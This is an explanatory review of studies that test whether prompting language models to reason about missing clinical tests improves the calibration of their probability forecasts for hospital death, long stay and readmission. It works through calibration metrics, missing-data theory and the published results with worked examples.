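# Does asking a language model to reason about missing data improve the calibration of its predictions?

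## Calibration, missing data and what the prompts ask for

A large language model can read a description of a hospital patient and estimate the probability that the patient will die during the stay, even if it has never trained on that hospital's data. Such descriptions are rarely complete, because doctors order only some of the possible tests. Researchers have therefore tried prompting the model to think about what is missing before it gives a probability. The two studies that bear most directly on this idea are *Mind the data gap* (2025) and *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2026), both by Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi of Columbia University.

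The second of these contains a short invented record of the kind the models had to judge. The patient is a 65-year-old man in a hospital unit for emergency admissions. His heart rate is 88, his mean blood pressure 70, his oxygen saturation 96% and his white cell count 12.5. Lactate and troponin I, a marker of heart damage, are listed as "Not measured". The task is to use data from the first 48 hours to estimate his risk of dying in the unit. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and doctors often order the test when they suspect sepsis or shock. Nobody ordered it for this man, so a good forecaster has to decide whether that should change the estimate.

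### Two ways to read a gap

One response is to treat the missing value as evidence about the outcome. If doctors measure lactate mainly in patients who look very ill, a patient without a lactate result probably did not look very ill, and his risk is lower than the rest of the record suggests. The epidemiologist Groenwold makes the same argument about cholesterol in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (2020). A family doctor who sees no reason to measure cholesterol has probably already judged the patient's heart risk to be low, so an absent measurement suggests a better prognosis than any measured value. In his simulation of 20,000 patients, 34% of all patients had the outcome, but only about 20% of those with a missing value did. About half the values were missing, so the risk among the other patients must have been close to 48%.

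The other response is to treat the missing result as a reason to be less certain. A high lactate would have raised the estimate and a normal one would have lowered it, so a forecaster who doesn't know the result should avoid extreme estimates.

Invented figures show how much the forecasts from these responses can differ. Suppose that 20% of patients whose recorded values resemble this man's have a high lactate, and that 40% of those patients die, compared with 5% of the rest. If the test is missing for reasons unrelated to the patient, the right forecast is the weighted average of the two risks, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. If doctors instead skip the test mostly in patients who look well, so that only 5% of unmeasured patients have a high lactate, the right forecast falls to 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 5%, or about 7%. A forecaster who treats the missing test as a reason for doubt, and therefore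 moves toward 50%, might write 25%.

The 12% already accounts for all the uncertainty about the lactate, so it needs no further hedging. A properly cautious estimate moves away from 40% and 5% toward the average for similar patients, which is far below 50% when the outcome is rare. In that case, treating the missing test as good news lowers the estimate, while hedging toward 50% raises it. For a patient whose other values suggest an 80% risk, both would lower it. A missing test can also be bad news. In a logistic regression (a standard statistical model) that the Columbia group fitted to hospital data, some missing tests were associated with a higher risk of death and others with a lower one.

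The second response has a human precedent. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) asked people general-knowledge questions and how confident they were in each answer. Some participants first had to write down two pieces of missing information that would have helped them. Their overconfidence, meaning average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, was 15.5 points, compared with 23.5 for a group that didn't do the exercise. In another experiment, in which the same people answered with and without the exercise, overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. Accuracy did not improve significantly. Overconfidence fell mostly on topics where people had been overconfident to begin with (from 15.3 points to 6.8), and confidence hardly changed on other topics, although the statistical evidence for this difference was marginal. Walters and colleagues expected thinking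 about unknowns to move judgments toward an "ignorance prior", which is one half when there are two possible answers. They also expected the exercise to work only for people who know enough to recognize what they are missing.

### How to score a stated probability

A verbalized probability is a number, such as "30%", that a model writes in its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish it from two other signs of confidence: behavior such as hedging or refusing, and the probabilities that the model assigns internally to each token, the word fragments that make up its text. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, as Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. They gave 17 models facts about people in a US census survey and asked them to predict outcomes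 such as an income above $50,000. For models trained to follow instructions, asking for a written number gave much better calibrated forecasts than using the token probabilities of the answers A and B, but slightly lower predictive power. The Columbia studies use verbalized probabilities throughout.

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the cases given 30%, about 30% turn out positive. The usual summary of how far a forecaster departs from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

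ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |oₖ − pₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, N is the total number of cases, oₖ is the share of cases in the bin that were positive, and pₖ is the average probability stated for all cases in the bin. A lower value means better calibration.

For example, a forecaster gives 50 of 100 patients a 40% risk of death, and 10 of them (20%) die. It gives the other 50 a 10% risk, and 2 of them (4%) die. The gaps between predicted and observed risk are 0.20 and 0.06, and each bin holds half of the patients, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.13.

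Log loss is the average, across patients, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A death forecast at 40% scores 0.92 and one forecast at 1% scores 4.6, where higher is worse, so confident errors weigh heavily. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had received a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

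The table gives all three measures for the forecaster above and for two alternatives, on the same 100 patients.

| Stated risks | ECE | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for one half, 10% for the other | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 20% for one half, 4% for the other | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 12% for everyone | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Correcting the two numbers removes the calibration error without changing the ranking. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which dividing every estimated cancer risk by 100 would make a model useless for deciding on surgery but leave its AUROC unchanged. The last row of the table shows good calibration with no ranking. Twelve of the 100 patients died, so a forecaster who writes 12% for everyone has a perfect ECE but doesn't distinguish between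 patients. Log loss penalizes both faults, and it has what Van Calster and colleagues call properness: on average, no other forecasts can score better than the true probabilities. ECE also depends on where the bins lie. If one group of forecasts is ten points too high and an equally large group is ten points too low, a bin containing both shows no error.

Suppose a new sentence in the prompt lowers the first forecaster's estimates for every patient, from 40% to 30% and from 10% to 5%. Its ECE drops from 0.13 to 0.055 and its log loss improves, but its AUROC is still 0.69 because it is no better at identifying which patients are at risk. The same sentence would worsen the calibration of a forecaster whose estimates were already too low. A fall in ECE after an instruction about missing data could therefore mean either that the model reasons well about the gaps or that its estimates had been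 too high and the instruction lowered them all.

### Outcome risk and confidence in an answer

This literature uses "calibration" for two different quantities. In the Columbia studies and the work of Cruz and colleagues, the model gives the probability of an event, such as a death. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. The model picks one of four options and gives its confidence in that choice. If it is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

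A model that knows the material can justifiably be certain of its answer to an exam question, but a patient's record does not settle whether the patient will live, so even the best possible forecaster will often have to give a probability like 12%. Cruz and colleagues point out that the outcome becomes more uncertain as the forecaster receives fewer facts. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from the case as presented aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from the forecaster's own ignorance epistemic, and calibration measures do not distinguish between them.

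An error that counts as overestimated risk in a clinical forecast can also count as underconfidence on an examination question. The forecaster above gave 50 patients a 40% risk of death, and 20% of them died, so its forecast was too high. If it had to pick one answer for these patients, it would pick "survives" with 60% confidence and be right for 80% of them, which is underconfident by the standard of the examination studies. A reminder to be careful could make this worse. If the reminder moved the forecasts toward the middle, from 40% to 45% and from 10% to 20%, the ECE would rise from 0.13 to about 0.21. Evidence that a prompt corrects overconfidence on examination questions therefore does not carry over directly to forecasts of death or readmission.

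### When a gap carries information

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which values are absent. Donald Rubin published this scheme in 1976, and papers such as *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) still use it. Lactate can illustrate its three types.

- Data are missing completely at random if the pattern of gaps has nothing to do with the patient. A laboratory machine breaks down on some days, and whoever arrives on those days has no lactate result.
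- Data are missing at random if the pattern depends only on values that the record does contain. The unit has a rule that nurses take a lactate sample whenever mean blood pressure falls below 65, and the blood pressure is in the record.
- Data are missing not at random if the pattern depends on the missing values themselves, even after one takes the recorded values into account. Doctors order the test when a patient looks gray and confused. The record says nothing about that, but such patients tend to have a high lactate.

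The name "missing at random" is misleading, because under the blood pressure rule the gaps follow the patient's condition quite closely. The term means that anyone who can see the blood pressure learns nothing more from the gap.

Whether a gap helps to predict the outcome is a separate question. Write Y for the outcome, O for the recorded values and M for the pattern of gaps. The Columbia group calls missingness informative if the gaps help to predict the outcome even when all the recorded values are known, that is, if P(Y | O, M) differs from P(Y | O). *The Missing Indicator Method* (Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition, under which any statistical link between M and Y is enough. Under the blood pressure rule, patients without a lactate result would die less often than the others. The gaps would therefore be informative under the looser definition but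 not under the Columbia group's, because blood pressure already accounts for the difference. The stricter definition is the useful one for a forecaster who has the patient's record.

The appendix of the second Columbia study connects the two classifications in a few lines. Let H stand for the missing values and U for any other factors outside the record that affect the outcome, and assume that O, H and U together determine Y. Suppose that the gaps depend only on what the record shows:

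P(M | O, H, U) = P(M | O)

By Bayes' rule, the distribution of everything hidden, for someone who knows both the record and the gaps, is

P(H, U | O, M) = P(M | O, H, U) × P(H, U | O) / P(M | O) = P(H, U | O)

The two terms in M cancel, so knowing about the gaps does not change the forecaster's beliefs about H and U. The forecast of Y is an average over H and U, so it does not change either: P(Y | O, M) = P(Y | O). Gaps that arise completely at random are a special case. In the lactate example, the forecast fell from 12% to 7% because the terms did not cancel. Lactate was high in 20% of similar patients overall, but in 5% of those whom doctors had not tested.

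According to the theorem, missingness is informative "if and only if" data are missing not at random, but the argument shows only that informative gaps must come from data missing not at random or from a direct effect of the gap on the outcome, as when a doctor overlooks a case of sepsis because there is no lactate result. The converse is false. If rich patients tend to withhold their income, income is missing not at random, but the gap does not help predict deaths in a unit where income makes no difference to survival.

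There is good reason to expect gaps in hospital data to be informative. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022) found that adding a record of which values were missing significantly improved predictions from methods that first fill in missing values with estimates. A study by Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), summarized by the Royal New Zealand College of General Practitioners, found that whether a laboratory test was ordered was associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests. This result meets only the looser definition, because it does not hold the rest of the record fixed.

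Groenwold's simulation shows that missingness can be a strong predictor, but that a model relying on it can fail when the reasons for missingness change. A model that used information about which values were missing reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for a reference model that had every value, because missingness also reflected an unrecorded risk factor. When he applied the same model to patients whose values were missing purely by chance, its AUROC fell to 0.54. When he applied it to patients who all had the measurement, its estimates were about ten percentage points too high on average. What a missing value indicates depends on how doctors decide whom to test, and they may change how they decide, perhaps because they have learned that the test predicts the outcome.

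A conventional model learns from data what a missing value means. In the simplest case that Van Ness and colleagues analyze, a linear model with one input and a marker for its absence, the prediction for patients without a value is the average outcome among such patients in the training data. A language model working zero-shot, with no solved examples in its prompt, doesn't have this average. It has to rely on what it learned about doctors' habits from its training text, which may not fit the hospital in question.

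### What the prompts contain

The experiments compare five ways of handling missing values in a prompt. The simplest, which is also common, is to omit the missing fields. The man's record then lists his heart rate and blood pressure but has no line for lactate, so the model can detect the gap only if it considers the test without a cue from the prompt.

A missingness marker shows in the record that a value was not measured. The line for lactate, for example, stays in the record with "Not measured" in place of a number. The first Columbia study used a slightly longer phrase that mentions the observation window. The marker does not include an interpretation of the missing value, which is left to the model.

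An open-ended instruction tells the model to interpret the gaps without saying what they imply. In the first Columbia study, the researchers told the model to treat missingness as "potentially informative" and to reason explicitly about why certain measurements might be absent and how their absence could affect the answer. They tried this instruction both with markers and with the missing fields dropped, so in some runs the model had to reason about gaps that the record did not show. The shorter version in the second study, called Implicit, reads "Analyze WHY specific features are missing", followed by a request to consider whether their absence bears on the outcome. Both wordings encourage the model to read a gap as evidence, but it could respond to either by lowering its estimate, raising it or hedging.

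A directional instruction tells the model how to interpret missing data. The second study's version, called Explicit, states that missing values reflect a clinician's decision that the patient is stable, and adds, "Use the absence of measurements as a protective signal." If forecasts improve, the model has shown that it can apply a correct hint, which is less demanding than working out for itself what a gap means. The hint also pushes every estimate in the same direction, so the earlier caution about ECE and general optimism applies especially to this prompt.

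Tahermazandarani and colleagues added one of three general warnings to their examination questions. The mildest reads "Note: Some clinical details may be incomplete." The next mentions ambiguous or partly missing information and asks the model to consider possible uncertainty. The strongest says that the information may be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and ends with "If uncertain, answer cautiously." In this part of their experiment, they removed nothing from the questions and kept the correct option on the list. The warnings encourage the model to be less certain, as the exercise of Walters and colleagues did, but they do not ask it to identify any specific missing information.

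The comparisons also differ in how much reasoning the model does without the added instruction. In the second Columbia study, every prompt requires a step-by-step clinical assessment, including those that don't mention missing data, and the instruction about missingness adds a second step. The basic prompt in the first study requires only a final percentage at the end of the response, so the added instruction there may change how long the model reasons as well as what it reasons about. The second study also has few-shot prompts, which include 20 or 50 solved cases from the same hospital unit and an instruction to look for local risk patterns in them. A model can use those cases to check, at least roughly, whether patients in that unit without a lactate result tended to survive.

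## Ten models and three hospital predictions

Kobayashi and colleagues posted *Mind the data gap* in November 2025 and presented it at ML4H, a symposium on machine learning for health. They gave ten language models hospital patients' records and used zero-shot prompts to ask for the probabilities of three outcomes: a long stay, death, and readmission.

The smallest models had 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Three of the ten models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and two from Meta's Llama 3.1 family (8 and 70 billion). OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, whose weights anyone can download, have nominal sizes of 20 and 120 billion. The others were Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion), Google's MedGemma (27 billion), which has extra medical training, and GPT-5, whose size OpenAI did not give at its release.

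The main sample was 5,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public research database of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, described in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). Kobayashi and colleagues then repeated the experiment on records from their own medical center, at Columbia in New York. The models may have trained on MIMIC-IV because it is public, but the group could guarantee that none had trained on the Columbia records. The models ranked patients less well on the Columbia records, which might mean that some of their success on MIMIC-IV came from having trained on it, or only that the two patient populations differ.

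The researchers tested each model under four prompt conditions. The prompt either dropped the missing fields or marked them as missing, and it either included the open-ended instruction or left it out. This let the researchers compare the effect of marking missing fields with the effect of asking the model to think about them.

### Forecasts that start out too high

Any effect of the instruction on calibration depends on how well calibrated the forecasts were without it. *Mind the data gap* gives each model's ECE only in charts, but Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) published exact figures in *MedJev* for similar outcomes in MIMIC-IV: death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days, and readmission within 30 days. MedJev is a 9-billion-parameter model that they adapted to medical data and compared with several others, including two from Alibaba's later Qwen3.5 family. None of the models in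 the table was trained on these outcomes.

| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | MedJev 9B: AUROC / ECE | Qwen3.5 9B: AUROC / ECE | Qwen3.5 2B: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2.6% | 0.926 / 0.29 | 0.899 / 0.43 | 0.711 / 0.02 |
| Long stay | 22.9% | 0.688 / 0.19 | 0.664 / 0.35 | 0.421 / 0.15 |
| Readmission | 20.5% | 0.671 / 0.27 | 0.650 / 0.37 | 0.501 / 0.19 |

These figures come from the probabilities of answer tokens, and the patients and prediction times differ from those in the Columbia study, but they still show how large the starting error can be. MedJev was very good at identifying the patients most likely to die, but its forecasts of death averaged 31.2%, and only 2.6% of the patients died. That 28.6-percentage-point difference equals its ECE of 0.286. The two numbers match only when forecasts are too high in practically every bin, so the whole calibration error came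 from forecasts that were too high overall. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) also found that models often ranked cases well but misjudged the absolute scale of risk.

The smallest model in the table had the lowest ECE on all three outcomes, even though it ranked patients much worse than the other two models and did no better than chance on two outcomes. So larger models do not reliably start out better calibrated.

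A prompt could improve MedJev's ECE for deaths simply by lowering every forecast. If it instead hedged each forecast by moving it a tenth of the way toward 50%, the average forecast would rise from 31.2% to 33.1% and the ECE would worsen by about 1.9 points.

### Gains for one model and losses for another

In the Columbia study, GPT-OSS 20B became better calibrated on length of stay but did worse on deaths. The gain on length of stay was largest when the prompt contained both the markers and the instruction, so that the gaps the model had to explain were marked. The effect of reasoning about missing tests therefore depends on the outcome being predicted as well as on the model.

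The instruction raised Qwen3 14B's ECE by more than 50%. Results were similar on the Columbia records, where GPT-OSS 20B's predictions improved and Qwen3 14B's predictions of death got worse. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that information about missing values helps some models and harms others.

### The regression

To look for a pattern across models, the researchers fitted a linear regression. The quantity to explain was the gain from an intervention, where a positive number means that the forecasts improved. They ran it separately for each outcome and for two measures of quality, ECE and AUROC. The published coefficients correspond to a formula of this form, apart from any constant terms:

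gain = β₁ × I + β₂ × S + β₃ × I × log(size) + β₄ × S × log(size)

I is 1 if the prompt includes the instruction, S is 1 if it includes the markers, and each is 0 otherwise. The coefficient β₃ measures how the effect of the instruction changes with model size. If it is positive, larger models gain more from the instruction or lose less. β₄ measures the same for the markers.

The table gives the estimates for the Columbia records, with standard errors in parentheses. Statisticians usually call an estimate significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

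| Term | ECE, death | ECE, long stay | ECE, readmission | AUROC, death | AUROC, long stay | AUROC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | −0.57 (0.21) | 0.08 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.59 (0.21) | −0.31 (0.21) | −0.38 (0.23) |
| Markers | −0.07 (0.21) | 0.33 (0.22) | −0.06 (0.22) | −0.26 (0.21) | 0.25 (0.21) | −0.29 (0.23) |
| Instruction × log(size) | 0.10 (0.20) | 0.36 (0.22) | 0.17 (0.22) | −0.04 (0.20) | −0.12 (0.21) | 0.08 (0.23) |
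| Markers × log(size) | 0.08 (0.23) | 0.16 (0.25) | 0.12 (0.25) | 0.08 (0.23) | −0.08 (0.23) | 0.00 (0.26) |

Only two of the 24 estimates are significant, and both are for the instruction's effect on death forecasts. About one would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance. The result for the calibration of death forecasts is more credible than that suggests, because the coefficient on MIMIC-IV was almost identical, at −0.56 with a standard error of 0.20. The patients differed but the models and the instruction were the same, so the agreement is good evidence about these models and weaker evidence about others.

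The instruction also made the models worse at ranking patients by risk of death, so it must have done more than shift every forecast by the same amount. Either it changed the order of the patients' predicted risks, or it made the models give the same forecast to patients who had previously received different ones.

The coefficients do not show how much the instruction worsened the predictions. If −0.59 were a plain change in AUROC, even a perfect model would have fallen to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. The gains must therefore be on another scale, perhaps a standardized one, so −0.57 should not be read as a rise of 0.57 in ECE.

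The instruction coefficient gives the effect for a model whose log(size) is zero, so its meaning also depends on how the researchers scaled size. If they measured size in billions of parameters, that model has one billion, far fewer than any they tested. If they first subtracted the average, it is a model of typical size. The instructions in reAIM-Lab's *EHR-missingness*, the study's code repository, cover selecting the patients and running the models, but not the regression. Without knowing the scaling, one cannot calculate how large a model must be for the instruction to stop doing harm.

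### Whether larger models benefit

The study's abstract suggests that larger models benefit from these interventions and that smaller ones can suffer. The calibration estimates lean that way, since all six size coefficients for ECE in the table are positive, as are the corresponding ones on MIMIC-IV. None of them is significant. The largest, 0.36 for the instruction and length of stay, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with either a considerable advantage for larger models or none. The matching signs are weak support because all of the estimates come from the same few models.

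The size coefficients for ranking do not support the claim. On MIMIC-IV, the coefficients for the interaction between the instruction and model size are negative for all three outcomes, so larger models tended to lose more AUROC, or gain less, when they received the instruction. On the Columbia records, two of the three are negative and all are close to zero. If larger models were better at working out what a missing test implies, their ranking should improve along with their calibration, because interpreting missing tests correctly distinguishes between patients who are otherwise alike.

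A positive size coefficient would not prove that the instruction helps larger models. On the Columbia records, the instruction coefficient for deaths is strongly negative and the size coefficient is small and positive, which could mean only that the instruction does less harm in larger models. Kobayashi and colleagues make this more modest claim in the appendix, where they write that "larger models tend to offset this negative effect".

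Size is hard to define for these models. Both GPT-OSS models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token, while the smaller has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion. GPT-OSS 120B is therefore the largest of the nine models with published sizes if total parameters are counted, but smaller than Llama 3.1 8B if only active parameters are. With so few models, moving one from the top of the scale to near the bottom could change the slope considerably. GPT-5's size is unpublished, so the regression would have to use a guess or leave it out.

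Size is also confounded with differences in training data and methods between companies. Only the Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Llama families include more than one size, so much of the comparison between large and small models is between different families. A cleaner test would vary size within a single family. In the group's second study, which did this with Qwen3, the pattern for the open-ended instruction was reversed.

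### How true information can make forecasts worse

It may seem odd that a forecaster could do worse after learning something true. Kobayashi and colleagues explain this by dividing the change in log loss into three parts. Let p be the true probability, f the probability that the model states, and q the best zero-shot forecast that the model's training knowledge allows. Then

change in log loss = ε* + Δ KL(p ‖ q) + Δ [CE(f) − CE(q)]

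Δ is the value with the information about missing data minus the value without it. CE is the cross-entropy, a forecast's expected log loss when outcomes follow p. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from using q instead of the true probabilities.

The first part, ε*, is the change in a perfect forecaster's error when it gets the extra information. It is negative if the gaps are informative and zero if they are not, because a perfect forecaster can ignore useless information. The second part is the error added by wrong prior knowledge. For example, a model may have learned from its training text that doctors skip a test for patients who are beyond help, when doctors in this hospital skip it for patients who look well. The last part is the error added by using the prompt poorly. A model may have learned what a skipped lactate test usually means and still give a bad estimate,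 for instance because a long list of unmeasured tests leads it to raise every estimate.

In an invented example of how these parts combine, 200 patients have similar records. Doctors ordered a lactate test for 100 of them, 17 of whom died. Of the 100 without a test, 7 died. To keep the arithmetic simple, the forecaster knows whether a patient had the test but not the result.

| Forecaster | Stated risk, untested | Stated risk, tested | Log loss | AUROC |
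|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the gaps | 12% | 12% | 0.367 | 0.50 |
| Reads the gaps correctly | 7% | 17% | 0.355 | 0.62 |
| Has the wrong prior knowledge | 17% | 7% | 0.405 | 0.38 |
| Knows the pattern but inflates every answer | 20% | 30% | 0.410 | 0.62 |

Interpreting the missing tests perfectly improves the log loss by only 0.012, while each of the two errors worsens it by at least four times as much. If a model was doing well by ignoring missing tests, a prompt that draws attention to them can therefore worsen its predictions more than it can improve them. This may explain why a marker or an instruction could make predictions worse even in a hospital where missing tests are informative.

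Log loss alone cannot show how much of a loss comes from wrong beliefs about doctors and how much from bad use of correct ones. The last two forecasters both score about 0.04 worse than the one that ignores the gaps, but for different reasons. In the formula, q cancels between the KL term and the cross-entropy term, so the equation holds for any q. Researchers can calculate the total change from a model's forecasts and estimate ε* by fitting a conventional model with and without markers, but they cannot directly observe the best forecast that a language model's knowledge would allow.

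In the example, wrong prior knowledge reverses the ranking, while inflated answers leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Inflation alone therefore can't easily explain the fall in AUROC for death predictions on the Columbia records. Wrong prior knowledge could explain it, but a model that used the prompt erratically could also have scrambled the ranking.

The formula has no term for model size, so it supports the conclusion about larger models only if we assume that they have learned more about how doctors order tests or use what they have learned better.

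### Answers without a usable number

The researchers discarded answers that did not contain a probability in the required format. On MIMIC-IV, Llama 3.1 8B gave between 68 and 189 such answers with the basic prompt, depending on the outcome. With the instruction alone it gave between 494 and 764, or 10% to 15% of the 5,000 patients. The table shows the same problem on the Columbia records, with counts summed over the three outcomes. Kobayashi and colleagues do not list GPT-5 among the models with such failures.

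| Model | Basic prompt | Markers only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 488 | 356 | 1,268 | 2,205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 2 | 1,402 | 843 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2 | 10 | 149 | 271 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53 | 120 | 260 | 261 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16 | 10 | 7 | 19 |
| Qwen3, three models | 43 | 52 | 42 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 613 | 558 | 3,128 | 3,603 |

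The instruction increased the total number of failures fivefold, while the markers did not increase it. The two Llama models accounted for 85% of the failures under the instruction alone, while Qwen3 and Mistral Small had few in any condition. One possible reason is that some models start discussing why tests are absent and never give the percentage that the prompt requires at the end.

The researchers scored only patients for whom every model had given a valid answer. This compares all models on the same patients, but the selection depends heavily on the model that fails most often. For length of stay on the Columbia records, Llama 3.1 8B alone failed to give a valid answer for 1,067 patients when the prompt contained both the markers and the instruction, so the researchers excluded those patients for the other models too.

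The exclusions could bias the results if failures were more common for certain patients. Very sick patients, for example, may have longer records, or records that give a model more to discuss. If they led to more failures, the published figures would describe how the instruction works on simpler cases. Predictions of death would be affected most because deaths are rare. If 2.6% of the patients died, as in the sample of Lee and colleagues, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 130 deaths. Excluding 700 patients at random would remove about 18 of those deaths, but excluding 700 of the sickest could remove most of them.

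A clinic could not discard patients in this way. If it used Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction, it would get no usable forecast for at least one patient in ten, and the ECE does not reflect this. The larger Llama 3.1 70B had the same problem. On the Columbia records, it failed 3 times with the basic prompt and 1,402 times with the instruction, more often than the 8B model.

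## Asking models why tests are missing in coronary care

In March 2026 Kobayashi and colleagues posted their second study, *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, a reworked version of the first. It covers one outcome, death, in 500 patients from a coronary care unit, which treats heart attacks and other acute heart disease. Four of the six models are Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the study mostly compares sizes within one family. The other two are Google's Gemma 3 27B and its medically trained version, MedGemma 27B. The researchers collected five answers per patient to reduce the effect of any single odd answer.

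Every prompt describes the model as an expert system for estimating clinical risk and requires a step-by-step analysis, so the open-ended instruction adds only one step, about the missing features. This design comes closer than the first study's to isolating the effect of reasoning about missing data. However, the added step also makes the analysis longer, which could itself affect the predictions. A control prompt with a second step about something else, such as the patient's age, would have shown how much of the effect came from length.

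It also matters whether the models could see the gaps they were asked to explain. The published prompts include a sample record with "Not measured" lines, but they do not show whether the prompts with instructions used that format. reAIM-Lab's code repository does not show this either, because its instructions describe only the first study. A published sample answer suggests that the markers were included, because the model mentions that arterial oxygen saturation, neutrophils and lymphocytes have no measurements, and it could hardly have picked out those three without seeing them listed.

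### Results for the open-ended instruction

The table gives the zero-shot ECE under three conditions. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers obtained by repeatedly resampling the patients.

| Model | Fields omitted | Markers only | Open-ended instruction | Change from markers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.544 | 0.539 (0.505–0.566) | 0.470 (0.441–0.494) | −0.069 |
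| Qwen3 8B | 0.318 | 0.328 (0.297–0.359) | 0.316 (0.289–0.346) | −0.012 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.260 | 0.260 (0.233–0.289) | 0.283 (0.251–0.311) | +0.023 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.297 | 0.285 (0.257–0.316) | 0.336 (0.307–0.368) | +0.051 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.332 | 0.317 (0.283–0.344) | 0.417 (0.387–0.442) | +0.100 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.338 | 0.340 (0.308–0.367) | 0.409 (0.380–0.438) | +0.069 |

The instruction clearly improved calibration for Qwen3 4B and worsened it for Gemma and MedGemma. For these three models, the intervals with and without the instruction do not overlap. The changes for Qwen3 8B and 14B are small enough to be noise.

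The instruction probably made Qwen3 32B worse, though the evidence is borderline. The model's two intervals overlap slightly, between 0.307 and 0.316, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. Their widths imply a standard error of about 0.022 for the difference if the two estimates are independent, so the rise of 0.051 is more than twice its standard error. The standard error is usually smaller than this calculation gives when the same patients appear in both conditions, as they do here.

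If the instructed prompts in fact omitted the missing fields, the first column of figures is the right comparison. With that comparison, every change has the same direction as before, and the same three models have intervals that do not overlap.

The markers by themselves made almost no difference, as replacing omitted fields with "Not measured" lines changed no model's ECE by more than 0.015. The researchers also checked whether the markers helped a language model on the same patients where they helped a logistic regression, and found a correlation near zero. A language model that interpreted the markers correctly should have improved on roughly the same patients as the regression.

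The instruction also worsened log loss for both Gemma models. Gemma's rose from 0.617 with markers only to 0.788 with the instruction, and MedGemma's rose from 0.649 to 0.763. The intervals for the two conditions don't overlap for either model. Predicting 50% for every patient would give a log loss of 0.693, whatever share of them died. Both models did better than that with markers only and worse with the instruction.

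MedGemma's medical training gave it no visible advantage in calibration, since its ECE was within about 0.02 of Gemma's in all three conditions. Kobayashi and colleagues say the standard Gemma model consistently gives calibrated probabilities, but that is hard to reconcile with calibration errors of 0.32 to 0.42.

### Forecasts far above the death rate

An ECE of 0.3 or 0.5 is so large that its source matters more than small differences between prompts. Kobayashi and colleagues do not report what share of the 500 patients died. *Simplified acute physiology score III is excellent for predicting in-hospital mortality* provides a rough guide. In its sample of 1,098 heart attack patients from the coronary care unit in MIMIC-IV, 137 (12.5%) died in hospital. Those patients were a selected group, so the rate in the Columbia study could well differ by several percentage points.

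If the death rate was near 12.5%, most of the calibration error must have come from forecasts that were too high. In a bin where the average forecast is too low, the gap cannot be larger than the share of patients in the bin who died, so across all bins these gaps can add no more than the overall death rate to the ECE. With a death rate of 12.5%, overestimated risk accounts for at least 0.41 of Qwen3 4B's error of 0.539 and at least 0.29 of Gemma's 0.417 under the instruction.

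If nearly all of Gemma's error was overestimation, as it was for MedJev's forecasts of death, its average forecast equals the death rate plus the ECE. That average would be about 44% with markers only and 54% with the instruction. Gemma's log losses in those conditions, 0.617 and 0.788, are consistent with these averages. If 12.5% of patients died, forecasting 44% for every patient would give a log loss of about 0.61, and forecasting 54% would give about 0.76. Forecasting 12.5% for everyone would give 0.38, far better than either Gemma model achieved in any of the three conditions.

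Errors on this scale are common in zero-shot clinical forecasting. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports a mean ECE of 0.239 for GPT-OSS 120B on risk prediction from irregular series of medical measurements. Such errors can be easy to correct. Lee and colleagues cut the ECE of MedJev's forecasts of death to 0.007 by recalibrating them.

The changes in calibration under the open-ended instruction are what one would expect if it had only shifted every forecast up or down. An average forecast about seven points lower would explain Qwen3 4B's improvement, and one ten points higher would explain Gemma's decline. Even after improving, Qwen3 4B was the worst calibrated of the six models.

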